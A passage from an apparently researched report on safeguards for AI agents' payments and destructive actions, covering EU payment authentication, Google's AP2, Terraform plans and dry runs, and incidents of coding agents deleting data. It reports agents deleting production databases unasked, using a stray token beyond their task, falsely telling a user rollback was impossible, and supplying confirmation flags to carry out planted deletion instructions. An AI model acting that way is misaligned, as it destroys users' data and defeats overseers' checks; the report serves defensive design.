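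### Strong customer authentication

The usual check is strong customer authentication. The payer gives at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). The proofs must be independent, so that a thief who gets one can't use it to defeat another. A successful check produces a code that the provider accepts only once. The provider must block the payer, at least temporarily, after no more than five failed attempts in a row.

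If an agent has the user's password and can read the codes sent to the user's phone, it can pass a check that requires both without involving the user. Passing the check then no longer shows the provider that the user agreed to the payment.

Providers have to authenticate the payer for an online payment unless an exemption applies. The table lists the exemptions most relevant to shopping.

| Exemption | Limit on one payment | Limit across payments | When the payer must still authenticate |
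|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value remote payment | 30 euros | 100 euros or five payments since the last authentication | After passing the running limit |
| Contactless payment in a shop | 50 euros | 150 euros or five payments since the last authentication | After passing the running limit |
| Trusted payee | None | None | When creating or changing the list of trusted payees |
| Recurring payment | The same amount each time, to the same payee | None | When setting up, changing or starting the series |
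| Low-risk remote payment | 100, 250 or 500 euros, depending on the provider's fraud rate | None | When the provider's risk analysis finds a warning sign |

Other exemptions cover fares and parking fees at unattended machines, transfers between a person's own accounts at the same provider, and certain payment systems for companies. The exemptions are optional, so a cautious bank can still ask every time.

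The trusted-payee exemption is the riskiest one for a user with an agent. Once the user has added a shop to their list of trusted payees, the bank may let the agent spend any amount there without authentication, although the bank must still monitor payments for signs of fraud.

### Limits that depend on the fraud rate

For low-risk payments, the limit depends on the provider's fraud rate, which is the value of its fraudulent and unauthorised remote payments over 90 days divided by the value of all its remote payments of that type. The provider can use a limit only if this rate is no higher than the one in the table for that limit.

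| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider that loses five cents to fraud in every 100 euros of online card payments can therefore exempt payments of up to 250 euros. If its fraud rate is above the permitted level for two quarters in a row, it must stop using that limit until the rate has been back at or below that level for one quarter. Auditors check the figures every year.

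Even a provider with a good record must score each payment in real time before exempting it, and look for warning signs, including unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or an abnormal location. An agent could easily show these signs, because it may run on a distant server and shop at four in the morning. It could also shop so regularly that its mistakes look normal.

### Why a limit per payment needs a running total

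An agent whose only limit is 30 euros per purchase can spend 3,000 euros in a hundred purchases. The low-value exemption prevents this by also limiting either the total the payer has spent or the number of payments they have made since they last authenticated.

Suppose a user authenticates and an agent then makes a series of 25-euro purchases online, with no other exemption available. Both limits in the regulation apply to "previous" payments, so the current purchase doesn't count towards either.

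| Purchase | Earlier payments in the series | If the provider uses the 100-euro limit | If the provider uses the five-payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Exempt | Exempt |
| Fifth | Four, totalling 100 euros | Exempt | Exempt |
| Sixth | Five, totalling 125 euros | Authenticate | Exempt |
| Seventh | Six, totalling 150 euros | Authenticate | Authenticate |

The limit on total spending triggers authentication at the sixth purchase, and the limit on the number of purchases triggers it at the seventh. The word "or" joins these two running limits, so a provider can apply either. If the two limits were not grouped together, the "or" would also exempt a payment of any size that met the limit on the number of purchases. The Commission is very unlikely to have meant this, because it would defeat the 30-euro limit.

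Because the current payment doesn't count, the payer can spend more than the headline figure before authenticating again, up to 130 euros under the total and 180 euros under the count. If each item is one euro, the payer can make 101 purchases under the total but only six under the count. A host has reason to use both, because a total limits how much money the user can lose and a count limits how many decisions an agent can make without anyone checking.

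The contactless rule leaves the word "previous" out of its count, so the count appears to include the current payment, which would make the sixth tap of the card the one that needs authentication. Anyone who writes a spending limit for an agent also has to decide whether the limit includes the current payment. Users will probably expect a 100-euro limit to mean that the agent can't spend 101 euros.

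Under the regulation, each authentication resets the running total to zero. That makes sense when a person is making the purchases, because authenticating shows that they still control the account. But when an agent is making them, a user who approves one 200-euro order hasn't looked at the five small purchases before it. Resetting after any approval would drop those purchases from the total, so the host should reset it only when the user has seen what the agent has already bought.

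A running total should also include money the agent has committed but not yet paid. According to its API documentation, Dakota counts a scheduled payment against the agent's budget for the period when the payment is due. The documentation describes one limit for each payee and another for the agent as a whole, and warns that software that reads only the payee limit could schedule payments that exceed the agent's overall limit. Reserving money this way would have stopped the agent that booked a flight and a hotel in parallel from going 100 euros over its trip budget.

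### Approval for one amount and one payee

Remote payments that need strong authentication also require dynamic linking. The provider shows the payer the amount and the payee, and the resulting code is tied to both. Changing either one cancels the code.

Suppose a user approves 80 euros for a pair of shoes and the agent then changes the basket.

| Change after approval | Is the approval still valid? |
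|---|---|
| Adding five euros for faster delivery | No, because the amount has changed |
| Applying a voucher that cuts the price to 75 euros | No, because the amount has changed |
| Buying the same shoes from another shop for 80 euros | No, because the payee has changed |
| Swapping the shoes for an 80-euro bag at the same shop | Yes |

Dynamic linking therefore cancels an approval even when the price drops, but keeps it when the agent buys the wrong thing. This protects reasonably well against a thief who wants to redirect or increase a payment, but less well against an agent that misunderstands its task, because the bank's code is not linked to the goods.

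The payer can also authenticate once for a batch of payments, using a code that covers the total and the named payees. An agent that has finished planning a trip could use this to get one approval for the flight, hotel and train. This wouldn't work for payments whose amounts or recipients aren't yet known.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, in September 2025. More than 60 companies backed the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2 is meant to address the problem that existing payment systems are built on the assumption that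 a person is clicking "buy".

AP2 records consent in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment, including the credential provider, which supplies the card or account details.

When the user is present, the purchase goes like this:

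1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the finished checkout.
2. The agent passes the details to a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary software controls without any language model.
3. The user sees the basket and the payment method there, authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and approves both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
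5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the current basket and takes the payment.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the merchant's checkout. If the agent swaps the shoes for a bag at the same price, the hash no longer matches and the merchant has to reject the purchase. AP2 therefore protects the choice of goods, which dynamic linking leaves out.

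AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats any participant that runs on a language model as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code for every check. An agent can propose a mandate but can't approve one on the user's behalf by sounding convincing.

AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign a mandate with its own key, in place of the user, after the user has agreed. The merchant then has to trust that company's account of what the user saw and approved.

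### When the user is absent

AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, near the stage and for no more than 1,000 dollars. The user may be asleep then and unable to approve the final basket. Beforehand, the agent restates the task as it understands it, and the user authenticates and approves open mandates, which set conditions for a purchase rather than specifying a finished one. When the agent finds a match, it signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider check the purchase against the conditions.

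AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the conditions that can apply to the money:

| Condition | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The smallest and largest single payment |
| Budget | The total of all payments under the mandate |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may pay, from on demand to once a year, and how many times |
| Allowed payees | Which merchants the agent may pay |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts it may use |
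| Execution date | The earliest and latest date of payment |

A mandate doesn't have to use every available limit. The main worked example caps the payment at 200 dollars, names one merchant, ties the payment to a particular shopping task and expires after an hour, and the agent spends 199 dollars. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, but a user waiting for a price to drop may have to leave a mandate open for weeks.

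Unlike the EU's low-value limit, AP2's budget check adds the new payment to everything already spent and compares the sum with the maximum, so the user can't lose more than the amount they agreed to. If each purchase is 25 euros and the budget is 100, the fourth purchase brings the total to exactly 100 and goes through, and the fifth fails.

A spending limit depends on every program reading the number the same way. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, so 200 dollars is written as 20000, but a shorter example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget's definition doesn't specify a unit, and its example is 1000.00. One developer could read a budget of 1000 as a thousand dollars and another as ten.

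Enforcing a budget also requires somebody to keep a running total of payments, whereas a price cap can be checked against the current payment alone. FARIGATE, a product that verifies agents' payments, records AP2's budget and recurrence conditions as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them. If a user signed a mandate with a 100-euro budget, a purchase that exceeded it could still go through unless another company in the payment chain was keeping count. To prevent double spending, AP2 also requires agents not to present another open mandate until they have received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule relies on the agent to follow it, and the agent is the one participant that AP2 always assumes to be untrustworthy.

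If the user's request is vague, the merchant can return an error that requires the user to approve the purchase in person. The bank that issued the card can also require its own check, which the user must complete on a trusted surface.

European law makes it harder for an agent to buy things while the user is absent. The 2018 regulation has no rule about AI agents, but dynamic linking requires an exact amount and payee. An open mandate for "up to 200 dollars" has no exact amount, so by itself it would not seem to satisfy the regulation's wording. The purchase would then need an exemption, such as the one for low-value payments or trusted payees, or it would have to wait for the user.

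### The next European rules

The EU's payment thresholds haven't changed since 2018 and will stay in force for some time. On 29 October 2026, the Council of the EU adopted its positions on a new Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive, and on 19 November both still awaited adoption by the European Parliament, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). Speakers at a webinar covered in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) said the rules will apply 21 months after ratification, which would mean the second half of 2028 if Parliament acts by the end of 2026.

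Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* notes that the EU's new payments regulation clarifies when providers must use strong authentication and how they should treat payments that the merchant initiates. This could matter when an agent buys something in the user's absence, because the purchase might count as the merchant's payment or the payer's. Providers will also have to offer spending limits and ways to block payments, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. The details will come in technical standards, most of which PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026) expects 12 to 18 months after the law enters into force.

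### How far the comparison holds

Payment law was written to stop fraud, and an agent's mistaken purchase usually isn't fraud. If a user authorises an agent to buy a printer cartridge and it orders the wrong model, nobody has stolen anything. The fraud rate that determines a provider's limits counts only unauthorised and fraudulent payments. A bank whose customers' agents ordered thousands of wrong cartridges could still have a fraud rate of zero and go on exempting payments of up to 500 euros.

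Authentication also does little to protect a payer who approves the wrong thing. A joint study by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, reported by The Paypers, put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at 4.2 billion euros in 2024. Card payments with strong authentication had about half the fraud rate of those without, though the two groups contain different kinds of payment, so authentication may not explain the whole gap. In credit transfers, users bore about 85% of the losses, largely because fraudsters had talked them into making the payments themselves. These victims could see the amount and approved it. A user who approves an agent's basket without reading it is in a similar position, except that the error comes from their own software.

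The coming refund right wouldn't help that user either. It covers consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their payment provider, if they report the fraud promptly to the provider and the police and weren't grossly negligent. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can show what the user agreed to and what the agent bought, but the specification doesn't cover who pays or how to resolve a dispute. If the agent bought the wrong cartridge within the agreed price and from an allowed shop, the evidence may well favour the merchant.

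Allowing payments below a set limit without confirmation is tolerable because someone other than the payer often absorbs the losses, and because providers know roughly how large those losses will be. Most agent actions have neither safeguard. If an agent deletes a folder by mistake, for example, no law entitles the user to compensation, and nobody publishes quarterly figures on how often such mistakes happen.

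A company could still borrow the idea of raising an agent's limit when its record is good and lowering it when the record worsens, but this would require a lot of evidence. If all purchases cost the same, the strictest card threshold, 0.01%, allows one bad payment in 10,000. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below that, a company would need to see about 30,000 purchases in a row without a mistake. For the loosest threshold, 0.13%, it would need about 2,300. A bank sees that many payments in minutes, but one user's shopping agent may never make them, so the company would have to combine records from many users of the same agent and start again when the model changes.

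Budgets for agents are also largely untested as a way to reduce confirmation prompts. Waghmare and Sufi's design lets an agent make compensable calls (class R2) within a budget approved in advance, but they set no budget when they replayed recorded runs. Their results therefore don't show how many prompts a budget would have removed or how many bad purchases it would have let through.

### Costs that build up after the call

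Agents can also spend money without making a payment. Renting a server or calling a metered API adds to a bill the company pays later, so there is no checkout where a bank could ask for confirmation. The call's arguments usually don't include a price either.

If an agent starts eight cloud machines at 6 p.m. on a Friday, at three euros an hour each, and nobody stops them until 8 a.m. on Monday, the bill is 8 × 3 × 62 = 1,488 euros. A limit on the price of each call would not prevent this, because the cost is zero when the agent makes the call. Metered APIs, by contrast, charge a definite but tiny price for each call. An agent stuck in a loop that makes 50,000 calls at two cents each spends 1,000 euros, even though no single call seems to need confirmation.

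A host can handle both by reserving the most that a call could cost before it runs. If *S* is the amount already spent, *R* the amount reserved for other work, *p* the price per hour and *t* the longest time the resource can run, the call can go ahead without a question when

*S* + *R* + *p* × *t* ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the budget. With 200 euros available and nothing yet spent or reserved, the eight machines fit only if they shut down within about eight hours. The shutdown has to happen automatically, because the agent's session may be over by then. If the host can't set a time limit, the possible cost has no upper bound, and that is a good reason to ask the user whatever the hourly price.

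A budget that only compares the bill with a maximum catches overspending too late. If usage figures are delayed by six hours, the eight machines will have cost another 144 euros by the time the host detects that the money has run out. An alert adds further delay because somebody has to read it.

Enforcing a spending limit can also do more harm than the overspending. Refusing to start a new machine is usually harmless, but stopping a running one may interrupt a service customers depend on, and deleting a storage volume to save its monthly fee may destroy the only copy of the data. A host can automatically block new spending that would exceed the budget but ask a person before it shuts down or deletes anything that already exists, unless the agent created it for the current task and nobody else uses it.

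## Can a dry run or plan show an action's consequences before approval?

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is a program that sets up servers, databases and networks from written descriptions. Its command `terraform apply` can create one test server or destroy a company's databases. The text of the command is the same in both cases, so a rule list can only allow it, forbid it or ask every time. If Terraform first works out what it would change, the host can allow the test server but ask before destroying the databases.

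### How a Terraform plan works

A team describes the infrastructure it wants in configuration files. Terraform also keeps a state file, a record of what it has already built. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how the program compares these two with the real infrastructure:

1. Terraform queries the cloud provider about each object in its record and brings a working copy of the record up to date.
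2. It compares that copy with the configuration.
3. It proposes the changes that would make the real objects match the configuration.

Terraform prints the proposal, called a plan, with a symbol beside each object:

| Symbol | What Terraform would do |
|---|---|
| `+` | Create the object |
| `~` | Change it in place |
| `-/+` | Destroy it, then create a replacement |
| `+/-` | Create a replacement, then destroy the old object |
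| `-` | Destroy it |

Planning changes none of these objects. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the user can save the plan to a file and later pass that file to `terraform apply`, which makes only the changes listed in it.

A Terraform plan leaves out anything Terraform doesn't manage, such as a server a colleague set up by hand. It also can't show values that don't exist yet, such as a new server's identifier, and marks them as "known after apply".

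### A one-line edit that replaces a database

In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance` when trying to add `storage_encrypted`*, a question on HashiCorp's forum, a user wanted to encrypt a running database. The edit was one line:

```diff
 resource "aws_db_instance" "postgres" {
   engine            = "postgres"
+  storage_encrypted = true
 }
```

Terraform's AWS plugin can't turn on encryption for an existing database, so it deletes the database and creates an encrypted one. An abridged plan would look like this:

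```text
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "postgres" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Someone who reviewed only the edit would see a security improvement. The plan shows that the edit would delete the database. The data would be lost too, because the replacement starts empty unless the configuration specifies a backup to load.

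Another line in the user's file, `skip_final_snapshot = true`, makes the deletion irreversible by telling Terraform not to take a last backup first. Terraform's printed plans hide most settings that aren't changing, so a reviewer would see the deletion but probably not this line.

The user lost nothing because the file also contained `prevent_destroy = true`, which makes Terraform stop with an error when a plan would destroy the object. This protects well when a person has overlooked something but less well against an agent, because the error message lists disabling the setting as one way to continue, and an agent that can edit the configuration can disable it.

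A safer way to encrypt an existing database is a blue/green deployment, which AWS recommends. An encrypted copy runs beside the original until the team switches over. An agent that reads the plan before applying it can look for such an alternative.

### A rule that reads the plan

Terraform can also write the plan as structured data, which a program can check without a model. The entry for the database would include these fields:

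```json
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.postgres",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
  },
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
}
```

HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* points out that a program can search each list of actions for the word "delete" to find every deletion, including both kinds of replacement. The whole rule fits in a few lines of Python:

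```python
def needs_approval(plan):
    return any("delete" in item["change"]["actions"]
               for item in plan["resource_changes"])
```

A host that used this rule would ask for approval for the encrypted database but not for a new test server. The rule doesn't depend on how the agent phrased the request, unlike one that searches commands for dangerous words.

A check that looks only for deletions can miss other harmful changes. Opening a firewall to the whole internet is an update, and so is cutting a company's backup retention from 30 days to one. Creating fifty large servers deletes nothing but may be very expensive. HashiCorp's hosted service estimates costs from the same plan data, so a host could check spending at this point too.

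An early version of *Terraform Testing*, a tutorial for the policy-enforcement program Open Policy Agent, uses a score instead. Creating a server adds 1 point, deleting one adds 10, and deleting a group of servers that grows and shrinks with demand adds 100. A plan can go ahead automatically if it scores below 30 and doesn't touch access rights, so a plan that only deletes servers can delete at most two.

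The tutorial's rule counts only the object types on its list, which doesn't include databases, so replacing the database from the forum question would score zero and pass. This gap is acceptable in a tutorial, but anyone who adapts the rule should give unlisted types the highest weight.

The structured plan can also contain passwords in plain text, even when the printed version hides them. Before sending a plan to a reviewing model, a host should remove everything except the objects' names, types and actions, plus any settings the review needs.

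### Previews in other tools

Many tools have a dry run, but these dry runs differ in how much of the real action they carry out. The rsync program in the table copies files between folders or computers.

| Preview | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | The object as the server would store it, or the error that would stop it | What other programs do once the object changes |
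| PowerShell's `-WhatIf` | Each operation and its target | Changes that the command's author didn't put behind the check |
| `git clean -n` | The untracked files Git would delete | Whether any other copy exists |
| `git push --dry-run` | The branches Git would update | The server's own checks; who has built on the overwritten commits |
| `rsync -n --delete -v` | The files rsync would copy and delete | Whether a file it would delete is the only copy |
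| Database transaction, inspected and rolled back | The rows that changed | Effects outside the database |

PowerShell's `-WhatIf` switch relies on `ShouldProcess`, the function that also produces its confirmation prompts. When the switch is set, the function prints a description of the change and signals the command to skip it. If a script starts another program that deletes files, the switch doesn't apply to that program, which may delete them during the preview.

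Kubernetes has the same problem with outside programs and handles it more strictly. Before its server stores an object, it may send the request to admission webhooks, separate programs that check or alter the request. Knative, which runs on Kubernetes, uses webhooks to fill in missing settings, for example, and Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* recommends a dry run for seeing the result. A dry run has to call the webhooks to be accurate, but calling them could set off whatever else they do.

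Each webhook's author therefore has to declare that it has no side effects, or none during a dry run. If any webhook involved lacks this declaration, the server refuses the dry run (Kubernetes, 2019). In *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user of the search software Elasticsearch reports that a dry run failed because the side effects of the software's webhook were listed as "Unknown". This is inconvenient, but better than running a preview that might change something.

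The declaration is still only a promise, like MCP's read-only hint. Kopf, a toolkit for building Kubernetes extensions in Python, declares no side effects by default, according to its *Admission control* documentation, so a developer who never considers the question still makes that declaration.

Even when it works correctly, a Kubernetes dry run stops at the point where the change would be stored. Much of what Kubernetes does happens later, when other programs detect a stored change and respond to it. For example, deleting a namespace (a named group of objects) eventually deletes everything inside it, but the dry run reports only the namespace.

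### Running a change and taking it back

A database transaction can go further than the other previews because the database really makes the change and then discards it:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'old';
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

The database reports how many rows it deleted, and the next line counts those that remain. The result includes the effects of triggers, code that the database runs automatically when data changes. If deleting an order also deletes its invoices, a query before the rollback will show that they are gone.

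The rollback undoes only changes to the database, not a call that a trigger has already made to an outside service. Some database commands can't be rolled back either. In MySQL, for example, deleting a table takes effect immediately. A host also shouldn't keep the transaction open while it waits for a person's answer, because the locked rows could hold up customers for hours.

It is better to roll back first, ask the user, and then run the command again. If the user approved deleting 40 orders, the host can commit the second run only if the database again reports exactly 40, and roll back otherwise. The count would be the same if 40 different orders now matched, so a careful host would compare their identifiers as well.

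### Changes between the preview and the action

A preview shows what an action would have done when the preview ran, so it can be out of date by the time someone approves it. To avoid applying an outdated plan, Terraform numbers each new version of its record of the infrastructure. A reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that a saved plan contains the number of the version it was based on, and that Terraform will not apply the plan if the latest version has a different number.

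The number goes up only when Terraform saves a changed record. If a colleague alters a server by hand after the plan was made, Terraform's record doesn't change, so Terraform still treats the plan as current. Terraform also doesn't track the contents of what it manages. HashiCorp's *Forcing Re-creation of Resources* gives the example of software crashing on a machine that is still running, which Terraform can't normally detect. Likewise, a database that was empty on Monday and holds 10,000 customer records on Tuesday looks the same in a plan.

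The risk is greater if nobody saves the plan. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* warns that on the company's hosted service, a team may review a preview that can't be applied. Terraform then calculates a new plan for the real run, and that plan may include changes nobody has seen. HashiCorp advises teams to approve plans promptly and keep only one waiting at a time, because applying one makes the others out of date.

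Git can tie a force-push to what the user saw. With `--force-with-lease`, the push can name the commit that the user expects to overwrite, and it fails if the remote branch no longer points to that commit. The check happens at the moment of the push, so it works however long the user takes to approve.

### Actions with nothing to preview

Many APIs have no dry run. An agent can preview an email's text, but not the recipient's reaction. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent in a negotiation can't find out how the other side will respond to an offer without making it. They contrast this with purchases, where the agent can get a price quote without committing anybody.

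A host also has no standard way to find out which tools offer a preview. Trofimov and Novikov note that MCP's four hints can't indicate this. A server can add a `dry_run` argument to a tool, but the host then needs separate information about what the argument does in each tool, and has to trust that the server implements it correctly.

### Finding the one line that matters

A person approving a long plan can miss an important change even when the plan lists it. Spacelift, which sells software for running Terraform, compares long plans to long code reviews, in which people miss things, and gives a sample rule that warns about plans with more than 50 changes. Suppose an agent's plan updates the labels on 59 servers and replaces a database. The summary would read "1 to add, 59 to change, 1 to destroy" without naming the database, and the approver would have to find it in several screens of text.

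A plan can also list changes that never happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes, only one of which Terraform made. Terraform had to reread some information during the run, so the plan listed everything that depended on it in case it turned out to be different. A user who has seen several of these false changes may start to discount the real ones.

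A correct warning can also be puzzling. In *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, a user made a small change unrelated to the database, but the new plan called for replacing the database. The only clue the user found was an encryption setting that didn't match the backup the database came from. Someone in a hurry could easily mistake the warning for a glitch and approve the plan.

For these reasons, a host should do more than paste the plan into its approval prompt. It can use the delete rule above to find the deletions and list them first, name each object, and state whether a backup exists.

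### Trying the action on a copy

When a tool has no preview, the host can run the action on a copy of its target. Some database services can branch even a large database within seconds, because the branch shares the original's data and stores only what changes afterwards. Some file systems offer snapshots that work the same way. An agent can run a migration on the branch, and the host can then report which tables changed, how many rows disappeared and whether the application's tests still pass.

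Running a migration script on a branch reveals things that no plan would show, because the script may contain ordinary code that nobody can summarise without running it. The team can then throw the branch away.

The copy has to be cut off from outside systems, though. A copied shop database still contains real customers' email addresses, and if the copied application has working email credentials, the rehearsal could email them all. The copy also can't reproduce live traffic. A migration that takes two minutes on a quiet copy may block a busy database for much longer, because customers are using the tables it needs to lock.

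### Having a model predict the effects

A language model can predict what almost any tool call will do, even if the tool has no preview or test copy. The idea dates from ToolEmu, a system that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023 to test agents. GPT-4 simulated the tools. When an agent tried to move money, for example, GPT-4 made up a plausible reply from the bank, and a second prompt checked whether the agent had done anything dangerous. Human reviewers rated about two thirds of the failures ToolEmu identified as realistic.

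ToolEmu could use plausible simulated replies because it tests how an agent behaves in situations that could happen. An approval prompt, however, has to describe what will happen to the user's actual database. A model that reads `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'old'` can predict that some orders will be deleted, but not whether there are 40 of them or 40,000. A confident guess could mislead the user more than having no preview.

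Models have become much better at reading code since then, and a script's effects depend partly on its code. But a model's answers can depend on how the question is worded, as Shi and colleagues found when they used a model to compare tools' code with the tools' descriptions. A host may therefore get a different answer if it prompts a model with "Is this safe?" rather than "What could this destroy?"

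Terraform would make a good test of whether a model can predict an action's consequences. A researcher could give a model the configuration, Terraform's state record and a proposed edit, ask which objects Terraform would replace, and compare the answer with the plan Terraform produces. Each test would need very few resources and would leave the infrastructure unchanged.

A model is probably more useful for choosing what to look up than for predicting an action's consequences. For example, it can turn the deletion above into a query that counts the rows the deletion would remove, and the database returns the number.

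### Tools that preview first and act second

Some tools have a built-in preview. The agent's first call returns a description of what would happen, and the tool acts only on a second call, which must include `confirm=true` or a token from the first reply. If the user asked to delete one old note and the preview lists 300, a careful agent can notice and stop.

But the agent makes both calls, so no person has to see the preview. Yao and colleagues put such tools in tier T2, along with tools whose `dry_run` argument the model can switch off. The tier accounts for roughly a tenth of destructive tools. Yao and colleagues also tested what models do with a confirmation flag. In the experiment with planted instructions to delete a note, one version of the server required `confirm=true` for any deletion.

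| Version of the test | Planted deletions attempted | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 180 | 180 |
| Flag required, not mentioned in the planted text | 169 | 127 |
| Flag required and mentioned | 175 | 172 |

The flag stopped about a quarter of the attempts when the attacker didn't mention it, and almost none when the attacker did. The models could find the flag in the tool's definition and in the server's refusal, and they supplied it themselves.

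DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted every planted instruction. But when the user had asked for a deletion, it set `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for confirmation. Although the deletion was legitimate, the model would have skipped a preview if the tool had offered one.

Terraform's saved plan has the same weakness when an agent uses it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform doesn't prompt for confirmation when it is given a saved plan file, even if the plan includes deletions, because it treats passing the file as approval. That makes sense if a person has reviewed the file first, but an agent that can run both the plan and apply commands can create a plan and apply it a second later, before anyone has reviewed it.

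The second step involves a person only if it requires something the agent can't supply. The host can ask for approval before running `terraform apply`, but its prompt must show the plan, because the command reveals only a file name. A stronger safeguard is to give the agent read-only credentials for the infrastructure. The agent can still make plans, but a separate program holds the credentials for making changes and applies only the exact file that a person approved. HashiCorp allows separate credentials but warns that Terraform can't detect whether both sets give access to the same account, so whoever sets this up has to check.

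## What went wrong in classification when coding agents destroyed data?

An agent that holds credentials for a live system can destroy data before anyone reviews its plan. Companies and individual developers have reported such losses since at least July 2025. In most cases, the outcome depended on a fact about the target that the command's text didn't show.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. A coding agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, running in the Cursor code editor on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy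 of the service for testing. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent found an API token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a POST request containing the mutation `volumeDelete`. Nine seconds later the database was gone, and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume, seemed to be gone too.

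The agent used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, so labels on Railway's own tools would not have applied. A rule that matched POST requests would also have covered harmless lookups, but a rule that searched requests for the word "delete" would have caught this one.

The agent misjudged which environment the volume served. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that a token can be limited to one workspace or one project, down to a single environment. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's token covered the whole account, whereas a token tied to staging should have failed to delete a production volume. But these levels limit only where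 a token works, not what it can do there, so Crane's complaint about a domain token that can delete volumes is still partly valid.

A delay would also have saved the data. Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before erasing a deleted volume, while the API erased it immediately. In code from another post by Abdelwahab, the deletion function runs immediately unless its caller requests a delay. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions.

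Early reports conflict about what PocketOS got back. Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and Railway couldn't tell him whether anything newer had survived. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the most recent months. But Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps disaster backups off site, even for customers who haven't set up any of their own.

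### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent builds and runs applications for users. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the production database anyway.

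An agent building an application has to change its development database constantly. A label or verb rule that asked for approval before every database change would have caught this deletion, but Lemkin would have had to answer the same prompt all day. The important fact was that the agent's changes could reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, but his statement doesn't make clear whether the agent had confused the two databases.

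The freeze and the instruction to show changes before making them existed only as text for the model to follow, so neither could stop a call. After the incident, Replit began separating development and production databases automatically and developed a planning-only mode, according to Fortune (2025).

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. But Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to his posts in a report held by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already said that rollback covered database changes, although the passage refers to the development environment. Masad said that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database,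 Then Denies It*.

### Gemini CLI, July 2025

In the same month, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. According to the user's reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, and the agent carried on as though it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can give the file the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before it.

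A rule list might well allow `move`, since moving a file normally destroys nothing. The agent was wrong about whether the destination existed, and listing the parent folder before the first move would have corrected that mistake. The user reported that the files were lost.

### A migration with Claude Opus 5, July 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure.

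Within about ten minutes, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma, a database management tool, can make this comparison using a shadow database, a disposable database in which it replays every past migration. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma erases the shadow database at the start of each run without asking. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address.

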